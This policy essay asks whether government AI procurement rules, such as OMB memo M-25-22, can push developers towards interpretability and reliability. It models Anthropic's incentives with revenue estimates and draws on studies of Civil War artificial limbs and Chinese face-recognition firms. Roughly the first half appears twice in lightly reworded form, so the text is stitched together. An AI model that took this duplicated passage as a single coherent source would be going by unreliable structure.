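# Government purchasing and AI safety: can buyers' requirements for interpretability and reliability change what developers build?

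## How a government buyer can influence what AI developers build

Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by governments. Governments buy artificial intelligence much as they buy vehicles or office software. An agency describes what it needs, companies compete to supply it, and the agency signs a contract with the company it prefers. A procurement requirement is a condition that a product or supplier must meet to win or keep such a contract. Most requirements concern price, delivery or function, but an agency can also set requirements for safety.

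One proposal in AI governance is for government buyers to do this far more often. If agencies refused to buy systems whose behaviour nobody could understand, predict or stop, developers would have a commercial reason to build better ones, which they might then sell to everyone. The developers who matter most are those building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

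A government buyer can decline a product but, unlike a regulator, cannot forbid it. The buyer can set conditions without a new statute and tailor them to a single use, but a seller who dislikes them can refuse to sell. The buyer's influence therefore depends heavily on how much the seller wants the sale.

### What a safety requirement could ask for

Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produces its outputs by examining its internal workings. For example, an air force engineer relies on it when she traces a false "tank" alert to a part of the network that responds to snow in the background.

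A system is explainable if it can give users reasons for its outputs, whether or not those reasons reflect its internal workings. A benefits system that prints "income above the limit" beside each refusal is explainable, even if the refusal was based on the applicant's postcode. A buyer who wants interpretability but writes "explainable" into the contract may get only printed reasons like these.

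Reliability means doing a task correctly and consistently across repeated tries and ordinary variations. A model that summarises veterans' medical notes should report the same drug dose on every run, whichever clinic's template the doctor used. Robustness means continuing to work correctly under unusual inputs, degraded conditions or deliberate attack. A drone, for example, must still navigate correctly when an enemy jams its satellite signal. A system can be very reliable but perform badly under attack, because ordinary variations don't include deliberate interference.

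Controllability is the ability of authorised people to direct, correct and stop a system. For example, an ambulance dispatcher has this ability if she can stop an AI agent halfway through rerouting vehicles and the agent stays stopped.

Assurance is evidence that a system has a claimed property. A navy that has tested an autonomous boat at sea for two thousand hours has assurance about its reliability, even though the testing did not make the boat more reliable. The cheapest form of assurance is an attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement.

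### How a federal agency buys an AI system

The main American rules for civilian government purchases of AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or memo M-25-22. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the Executive Office of the President that oversees how agencies spend and manage. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued it on 3 April, replacing M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), which his predecessor Shalanda Young had issued the previous September. The rules described below are from the April 2025 text. A 2022 statute requires OMB to have guidance on AI contracts, but a later director can rewrite that guidance without going back to Congress.

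The memo has large gaps in coverage. It does not cover the intelligence agencies or any AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons and military command. It also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, and AI that a contractor uses when the contract doesn't call for it.

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs needs a model to sort disability claims. Under M-25-22, the department convenes a team that will probably include specialists in purchasing, security, privacy and law. The team lists the risks and makes a first judgement on whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the output would be a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services, among other things. A safety requirement is easiest to add at this point, because it can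 go into the description of the job. For example, the description could require the model to give the same answer when the same claim comes in twice and to pass doubtful claims to a person. Those requirements would change which products suit the job.

Staff then look at what the market offers. OMB wants them to see demonstrations in conditions close to real use, and it strongly encourages them to specify results and metrics and leave the method to the vendor. This approach suits reliability much better than interpretability. An agency can set a numerical target for reliability because it is a result, but interpretability concerns how the product works inside, so a buyer who specifies only outcomes has no natural place to ask for it.

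The next step is the solicitation, the document that invites bids. Where practicable, the department must disclose in it that the use is high-impact. It must also tell bidders what documentation it will require, which should be enough for it to complete an impact assessment. A condition set in the solicitation binds every bidder equally, so officials don't have to negotiate it later with a company that has already won.

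When the bids arrive, the department must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" and should consider building a test environment on its own network. A seller whose system fails a safety requirement can lose the contract at this stage.

When the contract is awarded, the requirement becomes one of its terms. The memo's strongest passage for safety concerns continued testing. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. That data should resemble the live data as closely as possible, and the vendor should not be able to see it. Withholding the data stops the vendor from tuning its model to the test. As a weaker alternative, the agency may let the vendor run the tests, provided the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone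 else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable".

An agency official has to authorise the system before it goes live, and monitoring continues afterwards. AI products change after purchase, so a test of the March version proves little about the June version. OMB encourages but does not oblige agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, and that the vendor roll back to the old one if it does not.

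The buyer's last opportunity for influence is contract renewal. An agency that extends an old contract brings it under the new rules, and it can set criteria in advance for dropping a system. Much of the memo concerns vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot afford to switch suppliers. The remedies are portable data, clear licences and transparent prices. These measures seem intended to save money, but they also matter for safety because an agency can credibly threaten to leave a supplier only if it is able to switch.

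None of this covers interpretability. A footnote defines explainability as "an agency's ability to provide evidence or reasons for system output", and OMB adds that clear documentation does much to achieve it. Agencies are "encouraged, where appropriate" to prioritise getting such documentation, which a vendor could provide in a good manual.

### From the requirement to the laboratory

For a buyer's requirement to change what a developer researches, the buyer must first state it, then be able to test whether a product meets it, and then refuse sellers whose products fail. The revenue a seller can expect from passing must also be enough to pay for the research.

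The demand has to last longer than the research, and federal priorities change quickly. Most of M-24-18 applied to solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after its signature. Vought rescinded it eleven days later, on 3 April. Contracts for what the memo called rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had an earlier deadline of 1 December 2024, so that part lasted about four months. The replacement memo also covers competition, risk management and testing. But a developer planning a three-year research programme around the 2024 text would have seen its categories change within seven months, and requirements about the political neutrality of language models followed in 2025 and 2026.

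Requirements can also fail because they are hard to test. An agency can measure how often a claims-processing model makes the right decision, but it is much harder to check a seller's statement that its engineers understand why the model gets it right. If the agency cannot tell whether that statement is true, a seller that paid for the research bids on equal terms with one that makes the same statement falsely.

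Refusal is also hard because the agency wants the product. Phrases such as "where practicable" let officials proceed without a test, and the risk practices that M-24-18 enforced came with extensions and waivers. Such exceptions can be justified, and an agency with a backlog of sick claimants may be right to take an imperfect system today. But sellers learn from each exception how firm the next requirement will be. When a requirement is far ahead of the technology, every bidder is likely to fail it, and the agency must then either go without the product or relax the requirement.

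The fourth link is money. A government can be a huge organisation but still a minor customer. In an ordinary purchase, the seller compares the value of the contract with the cost of compliance. The government can strengthen this link by paying more, or by promising to buy a product that does not yet exist (an advance market commitment).

### The developer's decision as a sum

That comparison fits on one line. A developer that cares only about profit will invest in a safety property if

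s·R·m·Δp + K > C

R is the company's yearly revenue, and s is the share of it that comes from government customers. The margin m is the part of each extra dollar of sales that the company keeps after the cost of serving the customer. Δp is the change in the company's chance of winning government business if it meets the requirement. K is the gain from other customers who value the same property. C is the cost of the work, including any sales lost because the safer product performs worse or arrives later.

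Weak testing and waivers both act on Δp. Say that a compliant seller wins with probability p, that the agency waives the requirement with probability w, and that a non-compliant product slips through the test with probability f. A non-compliant seller then still wins with probability p·[w + (1 − w)·f], and subtracting gives

Δp = p·(1 − w)·(1 − f)

If a seller has an even chance of winning, the agency waives the requirement in one purchase out of five, and the test misses half the failures, Δp is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the agency accepts attestations and never checks them, f is 1 and Δp is zero. The government term is then zero regardless of the contract's size, except for whatever consequences the seller fears from being caught in a false statement.

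Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best company to try this on, because it has filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to 30 September 2026. Four such quarters give an R of $68 billion. According to the prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (International Business Times, 2026), contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of annual revenue, so using 1% overstates the government share.

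The margin is less certain. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, working from data on computing costs before the prospectus was public. Anthropic's own adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was 15%, but that figure also counts research and other spending which one more contract would barely change, so 44% is probably closer to what m should measure. With Δp at 0.2, the government term is

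0.01 × $68 billion × 0.44 × 0.2 ≈ $60 million a year.

The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Government share (s) | Margin (m) | Change in chance of winning (Δp) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 0.2 | $60 million |
| 1% | 15% | 0.2 | $20 million |
| 1% | 44% | 1.0 | $299 million |
| 10% | 44% | 0.2 | $598 million |

The yearly gain from the government, sixty million dollars, would pay for a respectable research team, but it is a small sum for this company. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the prospectus, puts spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the third quarter, or about $107 million a day, so the government money would cover roughly thirteen hours of that spending.

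Lost performance is a bigger obstacle than the research budget. If the safer model is slightly slower or less capable, other customers may spend slightly less. A fall of s·Δp/(1 − s) in other revenue cancels the whole government gain, whatever the values of R and m. Here, if commercial customers cut their spending by 0.2%, the investment no longer pays, even if the research was free. A specialist contractor with half its sales to government could lose a fifth of its other sales before reaching the same point. This is the main reason to expect procurement requirements to work better on defence suppliers than on frontier developers.

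A developer can avoid the trade-off by building a separate government edition. The commercial product then loses nothing, and C falls. But this also reduces any spillover, the effect of a requirement on products sold to customers who are not bound by it. Spillover is most of what advocates of the idea hope for.

The 1% figure may understate the government's weight, because companies invest for the sales they expect, and Anthropic expected many more sales to government. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises statements that Anthropic executives made to a federal court in March 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, had expected more than half a billion dollars in recurring public-sector revenue in 2026,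 and multiple billions within five years. If "multiple billions" means $2 billion a year, which is a low reading, the government term rises to $176 million.

The same statements bear on K. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, several times what the public sector was going to pay. One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers wrote in with concerns. So a government's opinion of a supplier can affect far more of its revenue than the government's own purchases do. I would not assume that safety requirements would have as large an effect, because the executives were trying to persuade a court to stop the blacklisting, and a national security designation frightens customers in a way that a failed reliability test might not.

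## How a government buyer can influence what AI developers build

Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by governments. Governments buy artificial intelligence much as they buy vehicles or office software. An agency describes what it needs, companies compete to supply it, and the agency signs a contract with the one it prefers. A procurement requirement is a condition that a product or supplier must meet to win or keep such a contract. Most requirements concern price, delivery or function, but an agency can also set safety requirements.

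One proposal in AI governance is for governments to do this far more often. If agencies refused to buy systems whose behaviour nobody could understand, predict or stop, developers would have a commercial reason to build better ones, and might then sell them to everybody. The developers who matter most are those building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

Unlike a regulator, a government buyer can decline a product but cannot forbid it. The buyer can set conditions without a new statute and tailor them to a single use, but a seller who dislikes the conditions can refuse to sell. The buyer's influence therefore depends largely on how much the seller wants the sale.

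### What a safety requirement could ask for

Interpretability is how well people can understand, from a model's internal workings, why it produces its outputs. For example, an air force engineer relies on it when she traces a false "tank" alert to a part of the network that responds to snow in the background.

A system is explainable if it can give users reasons for its outputs, whether or not those reasons reflect its internal workings. A benefits system that prints "income above the limit" beside each refusal is explainable, even if the model actually based the refusal on the applicant's postcode. A buyer who wants interpretability but writes "explainable" into the contract may get only printed reasons like this one.

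Reliability means doing a task correctly and consistently across repeated tries and ordinary variations. A model that summarises veterans' medical notes should report the same drug dose on every run, whichever clinic's template the doctor used. Robustness means continuing to work correctly under unusual inputs, degraded conditions or deliberate attack. For example, a drone must still navigate correctly when an enemy jams its satellite signal. A system can be reliable without being robust, because handling ordinary variations doesn't guarantee that it can handle an attack.

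Controllability means that authorised people can direct, correct and stop a system. For example, an ambulance dispatcher can halt an AI agent halfway through rerouting vehicles, and the agent stays halted.

Assurance is evidence that a system has a claimed property. A navy that has watched an autonomous boat through two thousand hours of sea trials has assurance about the boat's reliability, though the boat was just as reliable before the trials. The cheapest form of assurance is an attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement.

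### How a federal agency buys an AI system

The main American rules for civilian purchases of AI are in a memo titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22). Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it on 3 April 2025. OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President and oversees how agencies spend and manage. The memo replaced *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18), which Vought's predecessor, Shalanda Young, issued in September 2024. The rules described below are from the 2025 memo. A statute directs OMB to produce guidance on AI contracts, but a later director can rewrite that guidance without Congress's approval.

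The memo has large gaps. It doesn't cover the intelligence agencies or any AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons and military command. It also excludes common commercial products with some embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, and AI that a contractor uses when the contract doesn't call for it.

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants a model to sort disability claims. Under M-25-22, the department first convenes a team that will probably include specialists in purchasing, security, privacy and law. The team lists the risks and makes a first judgement on whether the use is "high-impact", meaning the output would be the main basis for decisions that seriously affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to services. A safety requirement is easiest to add at this point, because it can go into the description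 of the job. Different products will suit the job if the description also requires the model to give the same answer when the same claim comes in twice and to pass doubtful claims to a person.

Staff then look at what the market offers. OMB wants them to see demonstrations in conditions close to real use, and it strongly encourages them to specify results and metrics and let the vendor choose the method. This approach suits reliability, for which an agency can set a numerical target, much better than interpretability. Interpretability concerns how the product works inside, so a buyer who specifies only outcomes has no natural place to ask for it.

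The next step is the solicitation, the document that invites bids. Where practicable, the department must disclose in it that the use is high-impact. It must also tell bidders what documentation it will require, which should be enough for it to complete an impact assessment. Conditions in the solicitation bind every bidder equally, but officials have to negotiate any later additions with the company that has already won.

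When the bids arrive, the department must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable", and should consider building a test environment on its own network. A seller can lose the bid at this stage if its system fails a safety requirement.

When the contract is awarded, the requirement becomes one of its terms. The memo's strongest passage on safety says the contract must allow the agency to evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. That data should resemble the live data as closely as possible, and the vendor should not be able to see it, so that it can't tune its model to the test. A less strict option allows the vendor to run the tests, provided that the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for somebody else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable".

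An agency official must authorise the system before it goes live, and monitoring continues afterwards. AI products change often, so a test of the March version is weak evidence about the June version. OMB encourages but does not oblige agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor roll back to the old version if the new one falls short.

Renewal is the buyer's last chance to influence the developer. An agency that extends an old contract brings it under the new rules, and it can set criteria in advance for dropping a system. Much of the memo concerns vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot afford to switch suppliers. Its remedies include portable data, clear licences and transparent prices. These seem intended to save money, but they also matter for safety, because an agency's threat to leave a supplier is credible only if it is able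 to switch.

OMB's guidance does not address interpretability. A footnote defines explainability as "an agency's ability to provide evidence or reasons for system output", and OMB adds that clear documentation helps considerably with this. But it only encourages agencies to prioritise getting such documentation "where appropriate", and a vendor could meet that request with a good manual.

### From the requirement to the laboratory

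A requirement changes what a developer researches only if four conditions are met in order. The buyer must state the requirement, be able to test whether a product meets it, and refuse sellers whose products fail. The revenue a seller can expect from passing must then be enough to pay for the research.

Demand has to last longer than the research, and federal priorities change quickly. Most of M-24-18 applied to solicitations issued at least 180 days after its signature, or from 23 March 2025. Vought rescinded it eleven days later, on 3 April. The requirements for contracts involving what Young's memo called rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had an earlier deadline, 1 December 2024, so they lasted about four months. Some continuity remained, since both memos deal with competition and risk management. But a developer planning a three-year research programme around the 2024 text would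 have seen that text's categories change within seven months. Requirements about the political neutrality of language models followed in 2025 and 2026.

Requirements can also fail because they are hard to test. An agency can measure how often a claims model gets claims right, but it is much harder to check a statement that engineers understand why it gets them right. If the buyer cannot tell whether that statement is true, a seller that paid for the research has no advantage in bidding over one that falsely says it understands its model.

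Refusal is also hard because the agency wants the product. Phrases such as "where practicable" let officials proceed without a test, and the risk practices behind M-24-18 came with extensions and waivers. An agency with a backlog of sick claimants may be right to use such an exception to get an imperfect system today. But sellers learn from each exception how firm the next requirement will be. If a requirement is far ahead of the technology, every bidder is likely to fail it, and the agency must then either go without the product or relax the requirement.

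A government's influence also depends on how much it spends, and even a very large government can be a minor customer. It can pay more, or promise in advance to buy a product that does not yet exist (an advance market commitment), but in an ordinary purchase the seller compares the value of the contract with the cost of compliance.

### The developer's decision as a sum

That comparison fits on one line. A developer that cares only about profit will invest in a safety property if

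s·R·m·Δp + K > C

R is the company's yearly revenue, and s, the government share, is the part of that revenue that comes from government customers. The margin m is the part of each extra dollar of sales that the company keeps after paying to serve the customer. Δp is the change in the company's chance of winning government business if it meets the requirement. K is the gain from other customers who value the same property. C is the cost of meeting the requirement, including any sales the company loses because the safer product performs worse or arrives later.

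Weak testing and waivers both act on Δp. Say that a compliant seller wins with probability p, that the agency waives the requirement with probability w, and that a non-compliant product slips through the test with probability f. A non-compliant seller then still wins with probability p·[w + (1 − w)·f], and subtracting gives

Δp = p·(1 − w)·(1 − f)

If the seller has an even chance of winning, the agency waives the requirement in one purchase out of five, and the test misses half the failures, Δp is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the agency accepts attestations and never checks them, f is 1 and Δp is zero. The government term is then zero however large the contract is, and the seller's only remaining incentive is the fear of being exposed for a false statement.

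Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good test case because it has filed a prospectus for a public share sale. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026. Four such quarters make $68 billion, which will serve as R. *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (International Business Times, 2026) reports, from the prospectus, that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of annual revenue, so using 1% overstates the government share.

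The margin is less certain. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, working from data on computing costs before the prospectus was public. Anthropic's own adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was 15%, but that figure also counts research and other spending which one more contract would barely change, so 44% is probably closer to what m should measure. With Δp at 0.2, the government term is

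0.01 × $68 billion × 0.44 × 0.2 ≈ $60 million a year.

The table starts from that case and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Government share (s) | Margin (m) | Change in chance of winning (Δp) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 0.2 | $60 million |
| 1% | 15% | 0.2 | $20 million |
| 1% | 44% | 1.0 | $299 million |
| 10% | 44% | 0.2 | $598 million |

The yearly gain of $60 million from the government would pay for a respectable research team, but it is a small sum for this company. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the prospectus, puts spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the third quarter, or about $107 million a day, so the yearly gain would cover roughly thirteen hours of that spending.

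Lost performance may be a bigger obstacle than the research budget. If the safer model is slightly slower or less capable, other customers may spend slightly less. Losing a fraction s·Δp/(1 − s) of the other revenue cancels the whole government gain, whatever the values of R and m. Here that fraction is 0.2%, so if commercial customers cut their spending by that much, the investment is no longer profitable, even if the research was free. A specialist contractor with half its sales to government could lose a fifth of its other sales before reaching the same point. On this arithmetic, procurement requirements should work better on defence suppliers than on frontier developers.

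A developer can avoid the trade-off by building a separate government edition. The commercial product then loses nothing, and C may fall. But this also eliminates spillover, the effect of a requirement on products for customers it does not bind, which is most of what advocates of the idea hope for.

Today's 1% may understate the government's weight, because companies invest for the sales they expect, and Anthropic expected its government sales to grow. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises statements that its executives made to a federal court in March 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, had expected more than half a billion dollars in recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, and multiple billions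 within five years. If "multiple billions" is given a low reading of $2 billion a year, the government term rises to $176 million.

The same statements bear on K. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, several times what the public sector was going to pay. One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. So a government's opinion of a supplier may affect the supplier's revenue far more than its purchases do. The effect of safety requirements may be smaller, though. The executives were trying to persuade a court to stop the blacklisting, and a national security designation frightens customers in a way that a failed reliability test might not.

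A requirement changes the developer's decision only when C lies between K and K plus $60 million, which is a narrow range for a company of this size. If C is below that range, the developer would do the work without any government demand, and if C is above it, the developer will not do the work at all. Banks and hospitals want reliability as much as any agency does, so K is probably large for reliability and much of that work would happen anyway. Interpretability has fewer obvious paying customers, and $60 million may not cover the difference between K and C. A requirement could change more decisions if private buyers copied it into their contracts, because they have more influence over developers. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is an average of 5% each, at least five times the share from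 all government agencies combined.

The $60 million gain is yearly, but most research costs come at the start, so it also matters how long the requirement lasts. If there is a 50% chance each year that officials drop it, its expected life is two years and the expected gain totals $120 million. If the chance is 20%, the expected life is five years and the expected gain is $300 million, before discounting future gains. A developer could therefore gain more from a modest requirement that three administrations keep than from a strict one that lasts only until the next election.

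### Research, products and paperwork

A seller that responds to a government buyer's requirements can start new research, change its product or produce new paperwork. Outsiders can easily confuse these responses because sellers announce all three.

Evidence of new research would be projects, hires or computing time that a developer devoted to the property after the requirement appeared, beyond what it had already planned. Published papers and patents help, but a company can relabel old work, so budgets and dated internal plans are better evidence. Research also may not reach the customer. Sacra notes that in November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving cryptographically that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model. An agency might want such proof to confirm that the model it tested is the one now answering, but Anthropic has no plans to deploy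 FlashProve.

To get evidence that a requirement changed a product, someone has to run the same test on the versions from before and after the requirement, using data the seller has not seen, and find that the later version makes fewer errors or stops when told to. Running the test on the commercial version as well shows whether the requirement also affected what the seller offers other customers.

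If attestations, manuals and compliance staff multiply while test results stay flat, the buyer's requirements have probably produced paperwork rather than a better system. The paperwork has some value, since an agency cannot assess a system that nobody has described, and a good record may reveal an old fault. It can add to assurance without making the system more interpretable or reliable.

Even when a product really improves, the buyer may not be the cause. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 to fund its first research into reliable and steerable AI, long before it had a significant public-sector business. An agency that demanded reliability in 2026 and got a more reliable Claude in 2027 would have little basis for claiming credit. Sellers can also influence the requirement. Under M-25-22, officials study the market before they write the solicitation, so a requirement may describe what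 sellers were already about to offer. And a public failure can lead the agency to write a rule and the developer to fix its product independently in the same month.

The usual way to estimate a requirement's effect is to compare the sellers it covers with similar sellers it doesn't. Suppose that government suppliers' error rate falls from 10% to 6% after a reliability rule, while the rate among similar companies with no government business falls from 10% to 7%. The rule accounts for one percentage point of the four-point drop, but only if both groups' rates would otherwise have fallen by the same amount. That condition is hard to meet with frontier developers, because there are few of them and most sell to the government. Internal records showing that managers approved a project because of a contract would be stronger evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

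## Statistical studies of public purchasing: artificial limbs, face recognition and corporate science

Economists have compared government suppliers with similar firms in markets with better records than AI has so far. The most useful studies cover artificial limbs in two wars, face-recognition software in China, and research by large American companies. None of them examined a buyer that asked for interpretability or any other safety property, so the results apply to AI safety only by analogy, but they are evidence that the terms of a purchase can change what inventors work on.

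### Artificial limbs at a fixed price

About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the American Civil War with an amputated limb, and the government agreed to pay for artificial ones. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, studied how inventors responded. A board of physicians inspected each maker's model and, if they found it "serviceable", added the maker to a list from which soldiers could choose. In the second half of the war the government paid $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm. Makers could not charge the soldier extra, except for a few approved models with higher prices, for which the soldier paid the difference.

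One leading maker told the government that a leg cost him $150, though he may have overstated the cost because the government was his customer. Clemens and Rogers used the 1860 census of manufacturing to calculate that the payments covered about three-quarters of the cost of a leg and two-thirds of the cost of an arm, which implies costs of roughly $100 and $75. By either estimate, a maker who kept to pre-war methods lost money on every limb he sold to the government.

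The government was also a large customer. The industry produced about $53,000 worth of limbs in 1859, and the Union army then bought an average of $91,000 worth a year over the first four years of its programme. If other sales stayed at their old level, the government's share of the market was about 63%.

To measure the effect on invention, Clemens and Rogers counted American limb patents before and during each war, then compared the change with that in other medical and mechanical classes of patent, the control classes. They report the difference in log points, where one log point is a change of 0.01 in a quantity's natural logarithm. For example, if limb patents rise from 4 a year to 12 while a control class rises from 100 to 116, the logarithms rise by 1.10 and 0.15, so limb patents have risen by 95 log points more than the control class.

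The main estimate is 95 log points, meaning limb patenting rose to about 2.6 times the level predicted from the control classes. Other control classes give estimates of 85 to 102 log points, or 2.3 to 2.8 times. The rise was larger in the Civil War than in the First World War. British limb patents increased during the First World War, when Britain was fighting, but not during the Civil War. Spain stayed out of both wars and had no increase in either.

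The surge in orders produced more inventions, as one would expect, but Clemens and Rogers's more important finding is about what the inventors tried to improve. They closely read just over 1,200 patents, about 500 of them for limbs, and recorded which traits each one emphasised. Three traits concerned production: low cost, simplicity, and "adjustability", which meant making uniform limbs and fitting them to the wearer afterwards. Another three concerned quality: comfort, appearance, and attachments for particular jobs. They then used these readings to train a machine-learning model that looks for key words, similar words and the text around them. With its help they coded 745,558 patents from 1840 to 1940. Only 814 of those patents are for limbs, so the results on limbs rest on much less evidence than the total suggests.

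Before the Civil War, an average of 16% of limb patents emphasised each production trait. During the war that average more than doubled, while it stayed about flat in the control classes. In the First World War the average for limb patents rose only modestly. Arm patents turned more strongly towards cutting costs than leg patents did, which is consistent with an effect of government purchasing, because the government's payment fell further short of cost for arms. The industry's maturing, which can also lead makers to cheaper production, is an unlikely explanation, because the leading pre-war maker had held patents since 1846 and limb patents had shown no such jump in the 1850s.

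The formal requirement was the physicians' certificate, but the price probably did more to change production methods. Nobody had to check whether a maker had cut his costs, because a maker who didn't cut them earned less. Failing to meet a safety requirement carries no such automatic penalty. If an agency pays a fixed price for a model that sorts benefit claims, the developer collects the same amount whether or not anybody understands how the model works. A low fixed price could even make the model less safe, because the developer also keeps any money it saves by testing less.

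### Who chose the limb

Civil War patents also put substantially more emphasis on comfort, even though the makers were underpaid. Clemens and Rogers link this to soldiers choosing their own limbs. With the price fixed, a maker could attract soldiers only by offering a limb they preferred to wear.

By the First World War, much of that choice had passed to military doctors. The war left about 300,000 amputees worldwide, only 4,000 of them American, and American firms supplied much of the European demand. Officials in the United States and Britain wanted these men back at work. The American army made it almost impossible for an amputee to leave the service without spending months in rehabilitation and wearing a standard-issue limb every day. Some medical staff recommended pounding the stump on a firm surface to toughen it. Inventors' priorities changed in the same direction, and their patents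 put less emphasis on comfort and more on interchangeable attachments for tasks such as welding and woodworking.

The evidence on work attachments is weaker than the evidence on comfort. A referee pointed out the attachments to Clemens and Rogers in 2021, several years after they had finished their close reading, so they relied on a keyword search. The rise in American patents is only marginally statistically significant, although British patents show the same pattern. In a summary of the 2020 version of their work, Clemens and Rogers also reported that First World War inventors paid more attention to appearance, but by 2023 they considered that evidence weak because the result depended on the choice of control group.

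A larger problem is that the contrast rests on two wars, half a century apart, that differed in much more than purchasing terms. Clemens and Rogers do not know exactly how governments paid for limbs in the First World War. They infer from general practice at the time that cost-plus contracts, which cover the seller's costs and add a profit, were common. They also acknowledge that several other factors could explain why the two sets of patents emphasised different kinds of quality.

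Patents are good evidence of inventive work, but inventors have reasons to praise their own products in them, so some of the emphasis on comfort may be salesmanship. Other records suggest that the products changed too. The number of limb manufacturers grew from 5 in 1860 to at least 17 in 1865. Makers with at least one patent supplied nearly all the legs and almost 90% of the arms that the Union army bought up to May 1866.

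The limbs were still not very good. When the government later offered Union veterans a choice between a replacement limb and cash, an overwhelming majority took the cash. By 1920, amputee veterans in Germany, Canada and the United States preferred to go without an artificial limb. The patent booms also faded once demand for American limbs fell.

If inventors respond to whoever picks the product, government AI may be designed to suit the officials who choose it, who are seldom the people subject to its decisions. A veteran whose disability claim goes through a model is in much the same position as an amputee in 1918. If the department judges models mainly by the staff time they save, developers will probably design them for that purpose.

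Wearers can also judge comfort easily, because they can tell within a few days whether an artificial leg hurts. Interpretability is much harder for an official or a claimant to notice. The history of artificial limbs supports the idea that buyers can steer invention towards properties they can see and reward, but it provides no evidence about hidden ones.

### Police data and commercial software

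A government can also help a supplier by giving it data it could not easily buy. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied Chinese firms that sell face-recognition software to the police. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang Province hired a firm to provide a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm with access to images like these can train its algorithms on them, then use the algorithms in products for other customers, such as shops that want to track visitors.

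The three economists identified 7,837 face-recognition firms and matched them to a database of about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They focused on roughly 900 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, mostly local police. They called a contract "data-rich" if local governments in the agency's area had bought more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" if they had bought fewer. They measured innovation by the number of software products each firm registered with a government ministry, and used a neural network to sort the products into government, commercial and general-use software.

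They then compared how much each group's output grew after the first contract. Because every firm had won public security work, the comparison controls for many of the benefits that any government contract might bring, such as money and a better reputation. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, or 20.2% of the pre-contract level. They also released 2.9 more government products, or 51.9% of the pre-contract level.

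The firms that won data-rich contracts were already older and better funded and had written more software, but the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The estimate also held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for the firms' earlier characteristics, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai or any contract in a firm's home province, where political connections might have helped.

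The measurements have weaknesses. Beraja and colleagues inferred what data each firm received by using the number of cameras, rather than observing it directly. Their neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time in validation, although stricter thresholds did not change the result. The researchers also counted products without measuring how well they worked, so a firm could release more programs without making them more accurate or reliable.

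A more basic limitation for this topic is that the comparison by Beraja and colleagues is meant to isolate the effect of data. Police forces in both groups wanted broadly similar services, and the study also controlled for differences in the tasks that the contracts specified, which removes much of the effect of what the police demanded. Data gives a developer the means to improve its product even if the buyer has not asked for any improvement, whereas a requirement gives it a reason to improve. Research on green building rules comes closer to testing a stated requirement.

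Beraja and colleagues also do not report how much of the firms' revenue came from government. The closest available measure is the number of products. Before their first contract, firms that later won data-rich contracts had registered about 27 products on average, 10 of them for government use. So the state was already an important customer for many of these firms.

Agencies could still use data to promote reliability. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, could let developers train on past claims in which staff had found and corrected mistakes. But it would have to hold some of those claims back for its own tests.

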